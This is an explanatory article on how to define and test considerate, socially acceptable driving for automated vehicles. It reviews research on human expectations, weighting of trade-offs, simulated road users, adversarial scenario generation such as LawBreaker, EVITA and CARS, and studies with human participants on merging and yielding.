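Common driving behaviour can still be unacceptable, as a 2022 Tesla recall showed. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" Beta, driver assistance software that a person has to supervise, could roll through all-way stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. It did so only on roads with low speed limits, when its view was clear and it detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Many American drivers do the same. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, nevertheless regarded the feature as a safety risk, and Tesla recalled 53,822 cars to disable it with a software update. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the feature.

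Tesla decided in advance that tens of thousands of its cars could roll through stop signs, including in cases where the software might overlook a cyclist, whereas a human driver who does so makes that decision at one junction.

The law sets the standard at stop signs, but no comparable rule protects a driver on the main road from a car that pulls out. If most people who pull out make the next driver brake at 2 m/s², that driver can expect to brake this hard but may still resent it every time. Automated cars that copied the habit would also make it more common, and later recordings would then seem to confirm that it was normal.

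Engineers can filter human driving data before using it to set a standard. The British draft requires comparisons with human drivers to use data from similar places and circumstances, and from people who are unimpaired, attentive and follow traffic rules. This removes drunk drivers and speeders. It keeps drivers who are inconsiderate but break no law, and engineers could remove them only if they already had a standard for considerate driving.

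Measured behaviour is more useful for judging whether a car is predictable. If almost every driver takes an eight-second gap and the automated car does not, the drivers behind will be surprised, and one of them may run into it.

### What people expect

Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues (2025), in *Being good (at driving)*, offer a vocabulary for separating what is common from what is right. Four of the seven main authors work for Waymo. They distinguish three kinds of expectation:

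- **Empirical expectations** concern what people will do, judging by experience.
- **Normative expectations** concern what people ought to do.
- **Furtherance expectations** concern what people could do to make traffic better than current norms require.

After a minor collision on a motorway, for example, a driver might expect from experience that the other driver will flee, but both ought to pull onto the hard shoulder. Leaving at the next exit might be better still, because they would cause less congestion and run less risk of a second crash there.

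Fraade-Blanar and colleagues call good driving "Drivership" and base it on society's shared expectations of how vehicles should behave, as long as vehicles can physically meet them. They consider widespread rule-breaking a weak benchmark, which fits the Tesla case. They are also wary of requiring a perfect record, because a driver sometimes has to break a rule to avoid a crash or obey a police officer.

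Drivership includes "socially aware" behaviour, such as not cutting in where local people would find it rude. Courteous driving never counts as Drivership if it is unsafe, which is hard to dispute, since stopping in fast traffic to wave a pedestrian across may get someone killed. But safe driving can count even if it is consistently discourteous, so anyone who has to validate a courtesy requirement needs a separate criterion for it.

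The taxonomy also provides no standard where people have not agreed on a norm. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues mention hands-free phone calls while driving, which some Americans consider dangerous and others accept.

TNO's *Competent Human Drivers Models for Assessment of Automated Vehicles* outlines a way to turn expectations of drivers into a test. Researchers first identify what people in a particular place expect, such as obeying the rules, fairness, comfort, short journeys and politeness. They write each expectation as a mathematical condition and decide how important it is relative to the others. They then find the range of values that corresponds to competent human drivers, and combine all of this into a criterion that also shows where a driver needs to improve.

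The car in the side road can illustrate how much the weights matter. Suppose the conditions are that the driver on the main road should not have to brake harder than 2 m/s², and that the drivers queuing behind the automated car should not have to wait longer than 10 seconds. With illustrative weights w₁ and w₂, a simple penalty is:

penalty = w₁ × (share by which braking exceeds 2 m/s²) + w₂ × (share by which waiting exceeds 10 s)

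If the car pulls out at once, the other driver brakes at 2.5 m/s², which is 25% too hard. If it waits for the next gap, nobody brakes, but the queue waits 12 seconds, which is 20% too long.

| Weights | Penalty for pulling out | Penalty for waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking 2, waiting 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | Wait |
| Braking 1, waiting 2 | 0.25 | 0.40 | Pull out |

Neither row is more correct mathematically. The weights express whether the driver on the main road or the people in the queue matter more. Such a penalty should also leave out collision risk, which belongs in a separate condition that the car must always meet. Otherwise, enough saved waiting time could offset the risk of a dangerous manoeuvre.

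TNO expects the weight of each condition to depend on how serious the encounter is and what local drivers prefer. Its outline gives no example weights or validation results, so for now the method is useful because it requires people to write these choices down. Deriving values from competent drivers also still requires deciding who is competent.

Specialists expect the early steps to be the hardest. For *Toward developing socially compliant automated vehicles*, Dong, van Arem and Farah (2025) reviewed 68 studies, interviewed ten experts and then surveyed 90 people from 29 countries, most of them researchers or consultants. Of six capabilities, respondents thought balancing several objectives would be the most feasible to model mathematically, and adapting to local culture and social norms the least. This suggests that engineers will find it much easier to combine conditions like the two above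 than to find out which conditions a particular town would want.

The ten experts found most current automated vehicles too cautious. They said these vehicles struggle with implicit signals, such as a driver slowing down to let someone go first, and adapt little to the driving cultures of different countries. These criticisms suggest that a standard for considerate driving needs a minimum as well as a maximum level of assertiveness. Dong and colleagues add that drivers may exploit a timid car by driving more aggressively around it.

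Only one of the survey's respondents came from the United States, which is an obvious gap for a standard that is supposed to reflect local norms. The study's authors acknowledge that they also paid little attention to pedestrians and cyclists.

### What people prefer when they see it

Many people find it easier to say which of two drives was better than to state a rule. For *The Reasonable Crowd* (2021), Helou and colleagues prepared 92 traffic scenarios, each with several trajectories a car could take, and asked people to choose between two of these trajectories at a time.

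The researchers also ranked 14 driving rules written by experts in a rulebook and used it to predict people's choices. For instance, one car might stay in its lane and pass a cyclist with 1.2 metres of clearance, while another crosses the centre line to leave 1.8 metres. If clearance ranks above lane keeping, the rulebook predicts that people will prefer the second car.

Helou and colleagues had ranked the rules by hand, independently of the choices, so the comparison tested the ranking. The 14 rules contained enough information to predict the choices with high accuracy. The rulebook did moderately worse than statistical models trained on the choices, but the reasoning behind its predictions was much easier to follow. Its errors also showed where rules might be improved and where they were missing.

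A study meant to produce a pass/fail criterion should ask people whether each drive was acceptable on its own, as well as which of two they prefer. If both cars pass a cyclist too closely, people asked only to compare them will still pick one.

Good predictions can also hide disagreement. If 60% of people prefer one trajectory in every pair, a model that always picks it predicts the majority perfectly but gets 40% of individual choices wrong. People comparing trajectories are also only watching, so they may mind a close pass less than the cyclist does.

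Passenger ratings have a similar bias because they leave out people outside the car, such as a pedestrian who had to step back from the kerb. Some drivers in the British workshops liked the idea of combining many users' ratings, as Uber does. When the participants chose the type of evidence they would trust most, 35 of 84 picked independent certification or audits, and only six picked people's experience from trials.

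### Whose expectations count

People in the same encounter can want different things from an automated car. Passengers want a smooth ride and to arrive on time, a pedestrian wants to know early whether the car will stop, and the driver behind wants it not to stop without reason. Local residents may not be part of the encounter, but they live with the speed and noise of cars that cut through their street.

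The British workshops found such a conflict in rural Norfolk. Drivers there wanted automated vehicles to recognise informal signals, cross road markings when necessary for a safe manoeuvre, and avoid frustrating others by being too cautious. Non-drivers from the same area wanted the vehicles to follow the Highway Code very closely, and one complained about people speeding and cutting corners around their village. If researchers had asked only drivers, as TNO's reference to local drivers' preferences might suggest, they would have missed the conflict.

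Even one person can give different answers in different roles. In an online study by Joo and Kim, which Dong and colleagues describe, participants thought it more ethical for a car to minimise total harm in a collision than to put its passengers first, but they preferred to use a car that protected its passengers.

Fraade-Blanar and colleagues draw on a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls, in which people choose rules without knowing their own place in society. On the road, they would not know whether they will be the driver, the passenger or the pedestrian. The researchers argue that this approach suits traffic because most people regularly switch between these roles. But a third of households in Leicester have no car, and someone who cannot drive never experiences traffic as a driver. A survey should therefore recruit people from each role and also ask everyone to imagine being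 in the others.

Some expectations have broad support. The Rees Jeffreys Road Fund reports on a survey of more than 2,000 people and two workshops about how a self-driving city bus should behave. One of the "ethical red lines" that emerged was that such vehicles should not take risks to save time or reduce cost. Those who write a standard can treat expectations like this as fixed conditions and weigh trade-offs only where people disagree.

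For those matters, an average can be misleading. The table below gives illustrative shares of people who find it acceptable when a car starts to slow down 2, 3 or 5 seconds before it would reach a pedestrian crossing:

| Car starts to slow | Pedestrians | Passengers | Drivers behind | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s before | 40% | 95% | 90% | 75% |
| 3 s before | 65% | 80% | 70% | 72% |
| 5 s before | 90% | 55% | 40% | 62% |

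Choosing by the average gives 2 seconds, although most pedestrians object to it. Requiring at least 60% of every group to find the behaviour acceptable gives 3 seconds. One could go further by giving pedestrians more weight, because they get hurt if they misjudge the car. The British draft takes a somewhat similar approach, saying that vehicles should avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users, but it doesn't cover behaviour that is rude without being dangerous.

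Whichever rule the authority chooses, the standard should contain the whole table, not just "3 seconds". It should state who took part, where and when, what they saw or read, and how many in each group disagreed. It should also state which body made the final choice and why. Then, if a town with many elderly pedestrians wants 4 seconds, its council can see that the original survey included few people over 70 and ask for a new one.

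The pass/fail criterion can also reflect the recorded disagreement. The car passes if most people in every group accept its behaviour and fails if most people in every group reject it. Human assessors decide the remaining cases after seeing the figures for each group. With the illustrative figures above, a car that slows down 3 seconds before the crossing would pass, while the assessors would decide on one that waits until 2 seconds before it, knowing that 60% of pedestrians objected.

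## How to test with simulated road users who respond

Engineers can use a dummy at the kerb to check whether a car starts to slow down at least 3 seconds before reaching a pedestrian crossing. To check whether the car also avoids a stand-off, in which it and the pedestrian each wait for the other, engineers need a simulated pedestrian that decides when to cross.

In a simulation, the other road users can follow a script, repeat movements recorded in real traffic, or respond to the tested car. A script is enough to test whether the car stops at a red light, because that rule applies whatever the others do. Replayed traffic adds movements that a test designer might not think to script, such as a cyclist swerving around a drain cover. Replay works well for testing whether the car detects other road users and predicts their next few seconds. It becomes unreliable once the tested car drives differently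 from the vehicle it replaces, because the others still react to the recorded vehicle.

Responsive road users choose each movement according to what happens around them. Engineers can write the rules for this by hand, derive them from psychological theory, or have a program learn them from recordings. An interaction test needs responsive road users, but its result also depends on how well they imitate people.

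### A collision that only happens in the replay

In a slow queue, a recorded driver follows another car at 6 m/s (about 22 km/h) with a gap of 8 metres. Engineers replace the car in front with the tested car, which drives 1 m/s slower for 10 seconds. The gap shrinks by a metre every second, so the replayed follower hits the tested car after 8 seconds and overlaps it by 2 metres after 10.

A real driver would have slowed down. If the driver takes a second to notice, the gap shrinks by 1 metre. Slowing by 1 m/s at a gentle 0.5 m/s² takes two more seconds, during which the gap shrinks by another metre. The driver then follows 6 metres behind, with no incident that anyone would report.

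Replay can also hide a fault. Suppose a driver on a main road braked to let the recorded car out of a side road. In the replay, the tested car pulls out a second later, into the gap the driver opened for the recorded car. The test shows a smooth merge but doesn't show whether anyone would have braked for the tested car.

### How a simulated driver can decide the verdict

The intelligent driver model is a common hand-written model of car-following. A simulated driver balances a preferred speed against a desired gap:

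desired gap = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (desired gap / actual gap)²]

Here v is the driver's speed, Δv is how much faster the driver is going than the car ahead, and v₀ is the preferred speed on a clear road. The driver leaves a gap of s₀ when stationary and adds a time gap T when moving. The maximum acceleration is a, and the comfortable braking deceleration is b.

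With illustrative values (s₀ = 2 m, T = 1 s, v₀ = 50 km/h, a = 1 m/s² and b = 1.5 m/s²), the follower in the queue first brakes at about 0.7 m/s² and eventually settles about 7 metres behind the tested car.

The value of T can also decide whether a car passes the test. Suppose the tested car pulls out at 5 m/s, 8 metres ahead of a simulated driver travelling at 6 m/s. The car passes if that driver brakes no harder than 2 m/s².

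| Time gap T of the simulated driver | Initial braking | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | None | Pass |
| 1 s | 0.7 m/s² | Pass |
| 1.5 s | 1.9 m/s² | Pass |
| 2 s | 3.3 m/s² | Fail |

The tested car does the same thing in every row. If the simulated drivers tolerate short gaps, an aggressive car passes because it meets the norm built into the model, which may differ from the norm on the road. The problem gets worse if the developers also trained the car among the same simulated drivers, because it has then learned what they tolerate.

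Engineers can reduce this circularity by taking the range of T from local recordings and reporting results across that whole range. They should also test with a model that the developers did not use for training. Even a well-measured T may change as automated cars become more common. In *Driver behavioural adaptations to simulated automated vehicles, potential implications for traffic microsimulation*, people followed more closely when the traffic around them contained more automated cars, which kept short time gaps.

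### How to validate a model of human behaviour

Researchers often use driver models without checking them against natural driving. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) looked at models used in software that plans around people's reactions. It found no evidence that two of the most common models, including the intelligent driver model, had been checked against natural driving for this purpose. It recommends testing a model on recorded traffic before building it into a car's software.

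The usual way to do this is to let the model predict recorded paths and calculate the average error, but a low average can hide the behaviour that matters. Suppose drivers move over to let someone join the motorway in 2% of encounters. A model that never does this is wrong by a lane width, about 3.5 metres, in those encounters. Even if it is perfect in all the others, its root-mean-square error (RMSE) is only 0.5 metres:

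√(0.02 × 3.5²) ≈ 0.5 m

A second model always moves over when people do, but its position is off by 0.6 metres everywhere. It scores worse, even though it is clearly the better model for testing courtesy.

*Beyond RMSE* (2022) listed patterns expected in human motorway driving, confirmed them in recordings, and looked for them in the output of three machine-learned models. The models reproduced some patterns, such as the car that is ahead passing the merging point first, but reproduced courtesy lane changes poorly. Newer models may do better, and engineers can apply the same check to any model.

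No model needs to be accurate in every respect. Markkula and Dogar (2022), in *Models of human behavior for human-robot interaction and automated driving*, recommend concentrating on the aspects of behaviour that most affect whether an interaction succeeds. At a crossing, for example, when a pedestrian steps off the kerb matters far more than how they swing their arms. They also warn against relying too much on machine-learned models.

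Even the decision to step off the kerb is hard to model. Markkula, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining human interactions on the road by large-scale integration*, combined several psychological theories in a model of encounters between drivers and pedestrians, and compared simpler and more complex versions. According to *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions*, simple models of rational choice could not account for certain patterns in how people behave, but the more complex versions could. A simulated pedestrian who steps out as soon as the gap exceeds a fixed number of seconds is therefore a poor substitute for a hesitant one.

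*A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers' behavior* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2024) presents a model of two drivers merging. The drivers communicate and respond to perceived risk, and the model does not assume that they are rational. It reproduces people's decisions about who goes first, their safety margins and their use of the controls, whereas earlier models typically covered only one of these.

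A model that passes all these checks may still mispredict how people respond to automated cars if the recordings contain no such cars. For example, people might hesitate longer when they see an empty driver's seat, and engineers can find out whether they do only from studies with real people.

### Searching for violations

Engineers can have a program search for situations in which a car breaks a rule, rather than wait for one to arise. One such method, which software testers call fuzzing, keeps varying the input to provoke a failure. *LawBreaker* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2022) applied fuzzing to traffic law. Itَ expressed 24 Chinese traffic laws as temporal-logic formulas and generated scripted traffic in which the autopilot Apollo might break them. The search tries to find as many different ways of breaking each law as possible.

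Apollo broke 14 of the 24 laws, and 173 of the generated tests ended in an accident. In one test, it had reached the stop line when the light turned yellow, but it hesitated and crossed on red. In another, it had room to stop at a yellow light but drove on and caused an accident. Scripted traffic is adequate for finding offences at traffic lights. The accident count is harder to interpret, because Apollo may have been unable to avoid some of the scripted vehicles.

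#### Scenarios from crash reports

Crash reports are another source of scenarios. Safa, Jiang and Zheng (2026), in *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL*, used a small language model, GPT-4o mini, to turn the text and sketches in American crash reports into structured descriptions. They compared 50 of these with descriptions written by hand. The model was 100% accurate on the weather, time of day and road layout, and 97–98% accurate on the road users' movements and the rules involved.

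A program generated 2,000 variations from each description, with different speeds and positions. The researchers ran the scenarios with Autoware, another open-source autopilot, while a rule monitor checked 11 Californian traffic rules. They compared the monitor's counts with those of two human assessors in six scenarios. The monitor and the first assessor agreed in all six, and each counted 13 violations in total. The second assessor counted one fewer in two of the scenarios.

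This is encouraging, but six scenarios are few, and the monitor and the assessors may have identified different violations even though their counts were equal. Most of the violations described, such as running a red light or crossing into the oncoming lane, are also easier to recognise than inconsiderate driving. Some may have been built into the scenarios. In one reconstruction, a brake failure forced a car into a junction, so the resulting violation does not show how the car's software makes decisions.

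#### Scenarios from descriptions

ROADLOGIC, the tool by Bartocci and colleagues, starts from a description of what should happen in a scenario. In an overtaking scenario, for example, car A starts 10 to 20 metres behind car B in the same lane, moves to the lane on B's left, and ends 5 to 10 metres ahead of B in the same lane. A logic solver finds a rough sequence of positions that fits the description. Motion-planning software turns these into paths the cars can physically drive while avoiding each other, and a monitor rejects any run that does not match the description.

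Bartocci and colleagues tried this with seven descriptions. In the first experiment, all 70 runs matched their descriptions, but runs from the same description were very similar. In a second experiment, with 50 runs per description, they sampled the starting distances and other values at random. These runs varied much more, but some did not match their descriptions and others timed out.

One run matched the overtaking description but was not a normal overtake. Car B moved into the left lane behind car A, so A ended up ahead of B in the same lane without moving back. The description had not required B to stay in its lane. Engineers should therefore watch a sample of generated scenarios before they trust a count of how many the tested car passed.

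#### Traffic made up of automated cars

EVITA, the tool in *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles*, puts the same driving software in every car, which can expose failures that tests with scripted traffic miss. In one example, an automated car avoids a scripted car. When the software drives both cars, with their starting points and destinations unchanged, they collide because each changes its path in response to the other.

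EVITA counts an interaction when a car changes its planned path and something nearby, such as another car or a traffic light, probably caused the change. Its genetic algorithm repeatedly combines and alters scenarios, favouring those with few cars and many interactions of different kinds.

The researchers compared EVITA with DoppelTest, an earlier tool that also uses several automated cars. They ran Apollo on a simulated street in Sunnyvale, California, with two to five cars. EVITA produced 53 collisions of 14 kinds, and DoppelTest produced 30 of 4 kinds. The kinds differed in the point, speed and angle of impact. EVITA also found more speeding and red-light violations.

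A collision between two copies of the tested software is hard to blame on unrealistic traffic, as long as the starting positions are fair. But the copies behave alike. If the software always relies on others to give way in a narrow street, two copies may collide where most human drivers would have stopped. If it always waits, two copies may block the street, although a person would have gone first. EVITA is therefore useful for predicting how a company's cars interact with each other, but it provides little evidence about how they interact with people.

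### Could the car have avoided the collision?

A search program that controls another car can always cause a collision by steering into the tested car at the last moment. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents CARS, a method for finding collisions that the tested car should have avoided.

At each moment, the program estimates which nearby vehicle poses the greatest threat and lets a learned model control that vehicle. The model learned realistic movements from recorded traffic, then learned in simulation to approach the tested car. After a collision, the program replays the other vehicle's path with a simulated reference driver in place of the tested car. If the reference driver avoids a collision, the program attributes the original collision to the tested car.

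Xiao and colleagues mainly used the anticipating driver from UN Regulation No. 157 as the reference. They compared CARS with three other programs that generate collisions, using recorded urban traffic:

| Program | Collisions the anticipating driver would have avoided | Time with physically implausible movements |
|---|---|---|
| CARS | 88.7% | 0.04% |
| SafeSim | 44.8% | 12.94% |
| Bezier-CAT | 21.1% | 73.08% |
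| STRIVE | 7.3% | 36.39% |

Without such a check, an engineer using STRIVE might report a long list of failures that mostly reflect impossible tasks.

The share of collisions attributed to the tested car also depends on the reference driver. For the collisions that CARS generated, it was 79.7% with the regulation's fixed-delay driver and 97.1% with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas for safe distances. The strongest evidence against the tested car is the 73.8% of collisions that all three references would have avoided. None of the three would have avoided 2.2%. The anticipating driver tends to brake earlier than people do, so it may avoid some collisions that a careful person would not.

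As in any replay, the other vehicle in the attribution step does not adapt when the reference driver brakes, so the result applies only to that one path. A vehicle that did adapt might have kept closing in.

The reference drivers can brake but not swerve. This may partly explain why the share attributed to the tested car fell to 57.5% in recorded traffic from German roundabouts, where vehicles often approach from the side. CARS also covers only vehicles and controls one opponent at a time. A version for pedestrians would need a rule for deciding when someone has stepped into the road too late for the car to avoid hitting them.

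### The 2026 behavioural safety assessment

Engineers can combine scripted and responsive traffic in one assessment. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a method for independent testers who have no access to a car's software. It consists of a Behavioral Competency Test, which resembles a driving test, and a Driving Intelligence Test, which estimates a crash rate.

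The competency test uses scripted encounters, such as a cut-in or a pedestrian crossing. In a cut-in, the other car keeps a constant speed and does not react once it starts to move over. The testers grade each case by how hard the tested car must brake and compare this with recorded human braking. They leave out trivial and impossible cases, run the rest three times each, and fail the car if it collides even once. They also classify its safety margins on a scale from aggressive to ultra-conservative.

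The intelligence test puts the car in traffic that responds to it. Each simulated driver has a small chance of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while, which leads to red-light violations, dangerous cut-ins and other mistakes. The researchers adjusted these chances until the mix of crashes resembled real statistics.

Crashes would still be too rare to count, so the program makes dangerous manoeuvres more frequent and corrects for this afterwards. This technique is called importance sampling:

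estimated crash rate = (1/n) × sum over n runs of (crash × natural probability / probability in the test)

The "crash" term is 1 if the car crashed in that run and 0 otherwise. Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens in one of 10,000 encounters in real traffic and the program raises this to one in 10. Each crash in such a cut-in then counts as 0.001 of a crash. If 20 out of 1,000 simulated encounters end in such a crash, the estimated rate is 20 × 0.001 / 1,000, or one crash in 50,000 encounters. This estimate is only as accurate as the model's natural probabilities. If the cut-in is ten times as common in real traffic as in the model, the true rate is ten times as high.

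#### Results

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) applies the method to Autoware.Universe, the latest version of Autoware, in a simulation of the University of Michigan's Mcity test site. The software passed 6 of 14 competency tests. It collided in 79% of the cases where someone crossed the road outside a marked crossing. In the intelligence test, it crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate.

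Autoware also behaved strangely in some of the tests it passed. It avoided every collision in the cut-in test but overreacted in 81% of runs. At marked crossings, it often waited several seconds after the pedestrian had left its path. Both behaviours could annoy or surprise the drivers behind.

The responsive traffic exposed faults that the researchers had not planned for. When another car edged into a small roundabout at a particular moment, Autoware changed its path and got stuck. At a green light, it stopped for a car that was facing a red light, because its prediction software did not account for traffic lights. It also kept going in roundabouts when aggressive drivers failed to give way, which led to several crashes. Liu and colleagues think it should have been more cautious, even though it had priority. The crash rate alone cannot support this judgement about good driving, but a reference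 driver could help to test it.

The simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. The rates are close partly because the researchers tuned the simulated drivers' mistakes to crash statistics. The match also doesn't show how realistically these drivers behave when nothing goes wrong, for example whether they let others merge. The researchers had no real data to compare with the simulated traffic density, speeds and waiting times at traffic lights.

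Liu and colleagues also tested two real vehicles on the Mcity track. A Tesla Model 3 with an older version of Full Self-Driving (12.5.5) passed all ten of its cases, five with a car turning across its path and five with a child-sized dummy crossing the road. Even if the ten cases had been a random sample, the true failure rate could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. The researchers describe the track tests as a demonstration of the method.

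The other vehicle, a Lincoln running Autoware, drove on the real track among simulated cars and crashed several times, as Autoware had in the simulation. When one simulated car ran a red light, the Lincoln slowed down but still hit it. In both the simulation and the Lincoln tests, Autoware was given the exact positions of other vehicles, so neither tested its ability to detect them.

Traffic law played only a small part. One of the 14 competencies concerned traffic lights, and the paper recommends that testers add more scenarios based on local rules.

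### Choosing the simulated road users

The right choice depends on whether the others' reactions affect the result:

| Requirement | Suitable road users | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping at a red light | Scripted | The formula for the rule |
| Avoiding a car that cuts in | Scripted, with a reference driver | That a careful driver could avoid the collision |
| Detecting others and predicting their movements | Replayed | That the tested car stays close to the recorded path |
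| Merging without making others brake hard | Responsive | Time gaps and braking in local traffic |
| Settling who goes first in a narrow street | Responsive, from a psychological or learned model | How often each side gives way in real encounters |
| Meeting other cars with the same software | Copies of the tested software | That the starting positions allow a safe outcome |
| A crash rate in ordinary traffic | Responsive drivers who make mistakes | How often real drivers make each mistake |
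| Reassuring a hesitant pedestrian | Responsive for early tests, then real people | When real pedestrians step off the kerb |

Engineers should also look for signs that a result is an artefact of the simulated road users:

- Another road user keeps going for several seconds when a person would have braked or stepped back. If the collision disappears once the engineers let that road user react, the replay or script caused it.
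- The result changes when the engineers use a second validated model, or when they change a parameter within the range of normal human behaviour, as with T in the merging example.
- The other vehicle moves in ways that real vehicles rarely do. Xiao and colleagues flag acceleration or braking above 7 m/s² and sideways acceleration above 3 m/s².
- Others give way to the tested car far more often than they do in recordings. A car that merges smoothly because 95% of simulated drivers make room may get stuck on a road where only 40% do.

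## How to test with human participants

Simulated pedestrians can help predict when a person would step off the kerb, but researchers need real participants to learn whether people feel safe. They put participants into traffic encounters, record what they do and ask them about it. The researchers have to choose who takes part, the setting, what to compare the automated car with, and what to measure.

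### Who takes part, and where

A participant can be another driver, a pedestrian, a cyclist or a passenger, and the role should match the requirement being tested. For example, if an automated car has to merge without inconveniencing others, researchers need to ask the driver behind it.

More realistic settings usually give researchers less control and fewer encounters:

| Setting | Advantage | Main drawback |
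|---|---|---|
| Game on a screen | Thousands of encounters at low cost | Little resemblance to real traffic |
| Driving simulator or virtual reality | Repeatable encounters without physical danger | Participants know that a crash cannot hurt them |
| Real car disguised as driverless | A real vehicle at a real distance | Few encounters, usually at low speed |

In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026), one participant controlled a pedestrian's speed by keyboard and another controlled a vehicle's. Participants earned points for crossing first and lost points for changing speed or colliding. Ninety-six people produced 3,456 encounters, which is enough to look for patterns in how people coordinate, but losing points is very different from facing a moving car.

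People's answers in a survey may also differ from what they do in an encounter. *Wait or cross?* (2026) lists a virtual-reality experiment with 20 people in Leeds that found no significant link between trust in automated vehicles and crossing decisions. In an online video survey of 589 people in China, those with more trust said they were more willing to cross. The countries, roads and sample sizes also differed, so the study method may not fully explain the different results.

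Researchers sometimes hide the driver of a real car so that it looks driverless. In *Understanding cyclists' perception of driverless vehicles through eye-tracking and interviews* (2024), the driver wore a costume that looked like an empty car seat and held only the lower part of the steering wheel. Each cyclist met the car eight times, four with the driver disguised. The researchers didn't mention that the car might be driverless until halfway through, so they could compare cyclists' reactions with and without that expectation. But the hidden driver still drives like a person, so this method tests reactions to a seemingly empty seat rather than to an automated car's driving.

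### What to compare and measure

In TRL's *Driver responses to encountering automated vehicles in an urban environment* (2017), sixty people drove in a simulator among cars that were programmed to behave identically and differed only in whether they had a sensor on the roof. At a junction, participants pulled into smaller gaps when 80% of the traffic looked automated than when 20% did, but they did not accept smaller gaps specifically in front of the automated-looking cars. An experiment like this can show what people expect of automated cars. To test how well a car drives, researchers have to vary the driving and hide which car is automated.

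Testers also have to decide whether each participant meets every version of the car or only one. If each participant meets only one, the groups can differ by chance. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026) randomly assigned 63 drivers to four road layouts, and six of the 12 participants aged 30 or over ended up with the same layout. If everyone meets every version, age and driving style affect all versions equally. The order should then be random, because people learn from one encounter to the next.

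Possible measures include braking, time spent looking at the other car, ratings and interviews. The best approach combines recorded behaviour with participants' judgements, as a study of merging did.

### The merging study

*Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov, 2025) groups the possible measures into four domains. It applies one measure from each to an automated car that predicts how the other driver will respond and plans its movements accordingly.

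| Domain | What it covers | Measure in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction effect | How the encounter makes the driver feel | Perceived safety, reported with buttons on the steering wheel |
| Interaction perception | How the driver interprets the other car's behaviour | Questionnaire after the drives |
| Interaction effort | How much attention the encounter takes | Time spent looking at the other car |
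| Interaction ability | How well the car carries out the manoeuvre | Collisions, and who merged in front |

Twenty people took part in pairs, wearing virtual-reality headsets. One car drove on a motorway lane while the other joined from a slip road. Cruise control kept both cars at a set speed until the merging lane began, and then the drivers took over. After ten practice runs, each person drove 40 trials, half against the other participant and half against the automated car. The trials between two people were the baseline for judging the automated car.

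The researchers told participants that they would meet only each other. This kept opinions about automated cars out of the results and stopped people from looking for differences.

There were three collisions in the 400 trials against a person and 11 in the 400 against the automated car. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few collisions, the car could still crash several times as often as a person. Scarì and colleagues are therefore too generous in concluding that, on traditional measures alone, the car would seem to merge about as well as people. Who merged in front differed significantly only when the participant was on the slip road.

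Human drivers did better on the other three measures. Participants in both lanes looked at the automated car for significantly longer than at the human-driven one. By the end of the merge, they reported feeling safe less often with the automated car than with a human driver. Thirteen of the 20 noticed that cars of different colours behaved differently, and several described the automated ones as unpredictable or aggressive. The automated car could have passed a test that counted only completed merges and collisions, even though other drivers found it hard to understand.

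Drivers also reacted to the car in opposite ways. Of the 13 who noticed a difference, seven became more cautious, for example by keeping a larger distance. Five took the initiative, for example by speeding up to get ahead. One said the difference had hardly affected them.

The colours helped participants remember which car did what, but may also have influenced the results. The automated cars were always green or grey, and one participant reported overtaking when they expected a car to behave dangerously because of its colour. Some of the extra looking may therefore be due to earlier encounters rather than the current one. Random colours would avoid this, but would make it harder for participants to describe each car afterwards.

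The simulated cars had no mirrors, so drivers had to turn their heads, and the headsets tired them. The analysis of looking time and perceived safety excluded collisions, which were the worst encounters. Most participants were students or researchers at Delft University of Technology.

### The yielding study

In *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles*, Yang, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether drivers prefer an automated car that responds to them. They recruited 56 New Yorkers, six of whom stopped because of motion sickness. The other 50 drove in virtual reality through four kinds of encounter at junctions where both roads had a yield sign. The automated car matched each driver's speed on the approach so that both cars reached the junction at about the same time.

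The other car then behaved in one of three ways. A responsive version used a neural network trained on encounters between human drivers to decide when to go. A second version was meant to always yield, and a third never yielded. Each participant met all three versions in all four encounters. The researchers analysed the 544 of 600 trials in which the participant had noticed the other car.

After each trial, participants rated their hesitance, relaxation and stress on five-point scales. The table shows how the responsive car compared with the other two:

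| Measure | Compared with "always yield" | Compared with "never yield" | Effect size (partial η²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxation | 0.55 points higher | 0.90 points higher | 0.180 |
| Stress | 0.49 points lower | 0.78 points lower | 0.151 |
| Hesitance | 0.39 points lower | No significant difference | 0.025 |

Partial η² (eta squared) compares the variation in ratings that the car's behaviour accounts for with the variation left unexplained:

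partial η² = variation due to the car's behaviour / (variation due to the car's behaviour + unexplained variation)

By a common convention, 0.01 is a small effect, 0.06 a medium one and 0.14 a large one. The car's behaviour therefore had a large effect on relaxation and stress but a small one on hesitance.

Yang and colleagues had expected the responsive car to cause the least hesitance, but the car that never yielded did equally well. Although 20 participants called that car aggressive, its intention was at least clear. The "always yield" car was confusing because it crept towards the junction at a slow, constant speed instead of stopping to wait, which one participant called "pushy aggressive". The study is therefore good evidence against creeping, but offers little evidence about a car that clearly stops to let someone go.

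Participants also rated how closely each car's behaviour resembled real traffic, on a scale from 0 to 10. The responsive car averaged 8.3, and the others scored 7.4 and 7.3. The car that never yielded was very stressful for one driver, who still gave it a 10 because it reminded them of real drivers. A high score therefore doesn't show that a car drives considerately.

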